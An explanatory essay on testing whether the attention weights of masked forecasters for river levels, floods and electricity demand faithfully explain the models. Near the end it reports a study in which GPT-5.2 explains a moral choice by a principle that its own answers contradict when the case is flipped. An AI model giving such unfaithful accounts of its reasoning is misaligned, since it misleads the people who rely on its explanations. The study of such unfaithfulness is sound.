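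InstaTran also did well when conditions changed. TFT and LightGBM, a forecaster built from decision trees, were both more accurate in the ordinary test. But when Hong and colleagues trained the models on May and June and tested them on July and August, when much more rain falls, InstaTran had a lower loss than either. This is the right kind of test for a causal mask because, as the CaT simulation showed, changed conditions can expose a false graph that an ordinary test would miss.

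### Does this evidence show faithfulness?

The version published in 2025 describes the model's interpretability as "consistent with common knowledge". That is a claim of plausibility, and the evidence supports it. But some of that agreement comes from the design, because the mask forces the weights to follow Hong and colleagues' causal graph. They point out that the weights don't follow it without the mask.

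The importance of rainfall isn't forced in this way, but it is hard to interpret. Hong and colleagues expect rainfall to matter more in InstaTran because it can reach the city bridges by two paths, directly and through the dam. But information about rain that takes either path ends up in the bridges' vectors, so the pooling weights on the three rainfall vectors don't include it. The low weight on Jamsu's past level is ambiguous too, because all six other city measurements may attend to that level and carry it into the forecast.

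Hong and colleagues also discuss two storms. In one, the dam released more water soon after heavy rain. InstaTran's weight on rainfall rose sharply, which they take as a sign that the model had found the real cause. In the other, the release came about 20 hours after the rain. The weight on the dam rose but the weight on rainfall didn't, which they take as a sign that the model understands context. Both accounts are plausible, but nobody had said beforehand what the weights should do in either storm, so it is unclear what pattern would have counted as a failure.

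The other results are evidence about forecasting more than about explanation. TFT's attention has the same 12-hour rhythm, so a forecaster can find the tides without this mask. In the summer test, DeepAR, a recurrent network without a causal mask, did about as well as InstaTran. Hong and colleagues don't report how InstaTran does in that test without its mask, so its advantage over TFT could come from other differences, such as TFT's larger size.

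A faithful explanation would show what this trained model does with rainfall. None of the experiments changes the rainfall input and checks whether the forecast responds as the attention weights suggest.

### What a mask leaves open

If a measurement may attend to only one source, that source's weight is always 1, because softmax makes the weights sum to 1. In InstaTran, Ganghwa Bridge may attend only to itself, so its weight would be 1 whether the model depended heavily on the tide or ignored it.

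Even with several permitted sources, the weights don't determine what the model computes from them. Suppose two forecasters may attend only to rainfall and soil wetness, and both give each a weight of 0.5. If the value vectors keep the two quantities in separate entries, the feed-forward part receives both and can combine them in many ways. One forecaster might add them, while the other multiplies them, so that rain raises its river forecast only if the ground is already wet.

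| Rainfall | Soil wetness | Forecast rise, adding | Forecast rise, multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The two models have the same mask and attention weights, and they make the same forecast in the first row. In the last row, rain on dry ground affects one model's forecast but not the other's. Anyone who wants to understand how a model uses rain needs to know this, and can't learn it from the mask or the weights.

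### Weights that follow the graph instead of the data

Attention weights sometimes contain less information than they seem to. In *GraphToolbox*, Campagne, Amara-Ouali and colleagues (2026) present software for forecasting with graph neural networks and use it to forecast electricity demand in the 12 regions of mainland France. In these networks, each node of a graph updates its vector from its neighbours' vectors. One kind of network weights the neighbours by attention, so the graph acts as a structural mask.

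In the first graph, all but one pair of regions were neighbours. The ten regions outside that pair therefore had the same permitted sources, and the network used the same attention weights for all ten, to within 0.00000004, on every test day. The rows for Brittany and Occitanie, at opposite ends of the country, would look identical on an attention map.

The cause is the formula for the score. Region $i$ scores region $j$ by adding a number $u_j$ that depends on the sender and a number $v_i$ that depends on the receiver, and then applying a function that shrinks negative results. When all the sums for a region are positive, softmax removes the receiver's part:

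$$\frac{e^{u_j+v_i}}{\sum_k e^{u_k+v_i}}=\frac{e^{u_j}}{\sum_k e^{u_k}}$$

The same cancellation happens when all the sums are negative. A newer version of the network can rank the neighbours differently for each region, but it hardly did so. The sender alone still accounted for 94% of the variation in the weights.

Campagne and colleagues then gave the network an extra input, a measure of how similar the demand curves of two regions are. The weights now differed from pair to pair, but they mostly reproduced the similarity measure that the researchers had supplied, with a rank correlation of 0.85. A map of these weights would look much more informative, since the network would appear to use similar regions to forecast each other's demand. But the extra input did not improve the forecasts. The error was 1,157 megawatts with it and 1,155 without it.

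In another experiment, attention did track how much each neighbour influenced the forecast. The researchers used a sparser graph that linked only nearby regions and trained the newer network on it three times. To measure a neighbour's influence, they replaced all its inputs with their averages for the year and recorded how far the forecast moved. They left out four regions that had only one neighbour, because that neighbour always receives all the attention given to neighbours. For the other eight, the rank correlation between attention and influence was 0.69. It was 0.81 in summer but only 0.26 in winter.

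On average, the network attended more to neighbours with more influence on the forecast, although a reader would have had little reason to trust the map in January. The neighbours' influence was also small. Replacing one neighbour's inputs changed a forecast by 27 to 146 megawatts, while replacing the region's own inputs changed it by 662 megawatts.

### Changing inputs inside and outside the mask

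Designers who claim their masked forecaster is interpretable could support the claim with a series of tests, if they decide beforehand which results would count against it.

The first step is to check for leaks, as described earlier, by changing an input that the mask forbids and seeing whether the forecast changes. Any change beyond rounding error counts against the claim.

In the Han River model, this check has to be done inside the model, because the mask lets every measurement influence the forecast for Jamsu. The mask blocks 94 of the 256 possible pairs among the 16 measurements, but none in the rows for the city bridges. One possible test is whether a change in rainfall alters the vector for Ganghwa Bridge, which the mask should prevent.

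According to the published equations, rainfall can change how the model averages Ganghwa's past. When the model attends over the hours, it computes one set of weights from a mixture of all the measurements and applies that set to each of them. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this step may blur the causal structure, and they repeat the masked attention afterwards to strengthen it, but repeating it doesn't remove the mixing that has already happened.

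The printed formula for the mask also wrongly multiplies forbidden scores by minus infinity, which would turn a negative score into plus infinity and give the forbidden source all the weight. The code probably does something else, since forbidden weights become zero according to the paper.

The next step is to run removal tests on the permitted inputs. To avoid the problem with recency in the influenza forecasts, these tests should compare forecasts that give a measurement a high weight with forecasts that give it a low one, changing that measurement by the same amount and at the same age in both. If the forecast changes no more when the weight is high than when it is low, the weights don't show what the model depends on.

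*HydroGAT* (2025) is a flood forecaster that limits attention to links between river stations in the same catchment. One station receives water from two others, 553 and 1688, and the model puts nearly all of that station's attention on 1688. The paper concludes that the model has recognised station 553 as an outlier and effectively ignores it. Changing the readings from 553 would test whether the model ignores them. If the forecast for the downstream station hardly changed, that part of the conclusion would be right, but the test would not show that the model ignores 553 because it is an outlier.

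A tester can shift an input by a typical amount instead of removing it, which keeps the input more realistic. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* reports an experiment on simulated data that raised each input by one standard deviation and measured the average change in the prediction. The changes agreed closely with the scores from the paper's attribution method, and more closely on linear data, where the model had learned the structure better. An explanation based on attention weights should have to pass the same comparison.

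### Wrong graphs and equal weights

As with the gene networks, a mask may improve forecasts simply because it removes inputs. To test whether the particular links matter, designers can train the same model with a wrong graph that has the same number of links. If the model forecasts as well with the wrong graph, the gain came only from having fewer links.

Campagne, Amara-Ouali and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Protocol for GNNs in Electricity Load Forecasting*, ran this control on 500 local power lines in Britain. They compared a graph network with the same network without links, and then rewired the graph to give each line the same number of neighbours but different ones. With ten days of data, the links lowered the error by 0.019, from about 0.79, and rewiring removed 93% of this small gain. With 30 hours of data, rewiring removed 52% of an even smaller gain. When they repeated the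 30-hour experiment with ten different rewirings, rewiring removed the whole gain on average, so relying on a single rewired graph can be misleading.

They also trained a separate model for each power line and gave it the average of the neighbouring lines' data. Randomly chosen neighbours provided 71 to 98% of the benefit that the real ones did, so the choice of neighbours mattered much less in these models than in the other kind trained on the same data.

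*The Merit of River Network Topology for Neural Flood Forecasting* (2024) found little benefit from using a river graph, even though rivers seem an ideal case for one because the direction of flow is known. One network scored 85.1% when each river gauge was isolated from the others, and 82.0 to 83.9% with the plain river graph, depending on the direction of the links. Another scored 84.1% with isolated gauges and 84.1 to 85.2% with the graph. A designer who tested the second network only with the graph might easily credit the graph for a score that was about as high without it.

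By contrast, the mask made a large difference in *Control Foundation Models across Changing Block Diagrams*, which compares two versions of the same pretrained forecaster for control systems, one with attention between all signals and one with a mask. The data come from a simulated machine that first receives test inputs from outside. Later, a controller computes the inputs from the machine's output. The mask allows the link from output to input only in this second phase. It cut the error in predicting inputs from 1.68 to 0.78 but did not change the error in predicting outputs.

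However, the masked model also received the time of the switch, unlike the other version. This information alone might account for much of the gain. Testing a mask with the right switching time but the wrong links would separate the effect of the timing from that of the links. The exact size of the gain is also uncertain, because the study used a single simulated machine and the reported settings were chosen after looking at the test results.

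A good result in this control doesn't prove that a graph is causal. In the CaT simulation, false graphs predicted better than the true one. But if any other links would have worked as well, the control can rule out the claim that the model benefits from the particular links it was given.

A similar control for attention is to use equal weights, as in the earlier experiments on PatchTST. The tester keeps the mask but gives every permitted source the same weight in the trained model. If the model's individual forecasts barely change, the differences between its original weights can't explain those forecasts.

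### Retrained models and simulated rivers

Designers should also train the model several times with different random seeds. If the explanations differ while accuracy stays the same, they shouldn't present any one of them as a fact about the river. Each explanation could still be faithful to its own model, since the models may have learned different methods. The explanations should therefore differ if and only if the models depend on their inputs differently.

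In the *GraphToolbox* experiment on the French regions, the attention rankings from any two of the three training runs had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.97, but the rankings by measured influence had correlations of only 0.03 to 0.89. A neighbour could keep its high weight from one run to the next while its effect on the forecast changed a great deal. The overall correlation of 0.69 between attention and influence comes from averages over the three runs. Someone who uses a single trained model, as most people do, can't assume that its attention weights match its measured influences that closely.

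Simulated data allow a stricter test because the designer knows the mechanism that generated them. *Global Explanations for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Models via K-Order Markov Approximations* (2026) distinguishes the causal graph that generated the data from the graph the forecaster learned, and treats any difference as an error in the model. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) judges an explanation against the model's own dependency graph, which is the comparison that tests faithfulness.

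Both papers are about graphs, which show what depends on what. In the example of rain and soil wetness, a graph isn't enough, because it is the same whether the two are added or multiplied. A designer could simulate two rivers, one for each rule, and train a copy of the same masked forecaster on each. Changing the inputs would show whether each model had learned its rule. If both had, someone who saw only the two explanations should be able to tell which model was which. If that person could do no better than guess, the explanations would be leaving out how the models combine their inputs.

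The simulation must not reveal the answer by accident. The explanation in IB-Forecast discloses the window's average, which could otherwise show whether a pulse was present, so Zheng and colleagues gave each pulse in their artificial data an average of zero.

### Predicting what the forecaster will do

Someone who understands how a model works should be able to predict what it will do when its inputs change. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to test language models' written explanations of their own answers. Most of the method carries over to forecasters and their attention weights.

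A language model answered a yes-or-no question, for example whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then had to predict how it would answer for a second patient who differed in at most two respects. They predicted once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

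If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the error rate falls from 20% to 14%, a gain of 30%. Across 18 language models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

Some explanations were much worse than the average suggests. Depending on the model, 5 to 15% of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. But it swerved when the men and women were exchanged.

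Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The gains were then 28 to 33%, compared with 30 to 36% for a model's own explanations. The difference was consistent, so the models' own explanations contained something extra. But a sensible explanation of a different model still produced most of the gain, so a gain alone is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

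A version for the Han River would ask people or programs to predict how far the forecast moves when the dam releases more water. Because the forecast is a number, the test would compare average errors instead of accuracies. Everyone should see the mask, since it is known before training and the test is meant to measure what the attention weights add. One group would also see the model's weights for that forecast, and another would see weights from a different forecast or training run.

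Suppose the group with only the mask misjudges the change by 10 centimetres on average, and the group with the correct weights misjudges it by 7 centimetres, which is 30% lower. If the group with the wrong weights has an error of 7.5 centimetres, then 2.5 of the 3 centimetres gained come from seeing any reasonable set of weights. The claim that the forecaster is interpretable fails if the correct weights help no more than the wrong ones, or no more than the mask alone. It would also be weakened if the correct weights often led everyone to the same wrong prediction.

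The changed inputs can come from real records, as the patient data in Mayne and colleagues' study did. Comparing two past storms with similar river levels but different dam releases would avoid testing the model on conditions unlike those in its training data.

### Which tests have masked forecasters passed?

Hong and colleagues report only part of one of these controls, a comparison of InstaTran with and without its mask. They report no check for leaks, removal test or test with a wrong graph, and they don't compare training runs or use simulated data with a known mechanism.

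Other masked models have done better on particular tests. *Mask2Cause* recovered known links in simple simulated systems, though from its gates, not its attention weights. Its partly open gates would also fail a strict check for leaks. The mask in *Control Foundation Models across Changing Block Diagrams* leaves all signals connected at one special position in the sequence. Information could spread from there to other times, so a check for leaks would have to cover that route.

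IB-Forecast masks stretches of the past instead of links between variables. It did well in removal tests on three datasets, but it recovered the planted causes only with some settings.

There seems to be no published test of whether a masked forecaster's explanation helps anyone predict how its forecasts will respond to changed inputs.

Hong and colleagues have published InstaTran's code, so others could run most of these tests on it. Their two storms would be a good place to start. If the weights are right, lowering the rainfall readings by the same amount should reduce the forecast more in the storm where rainfall had the higher weight.
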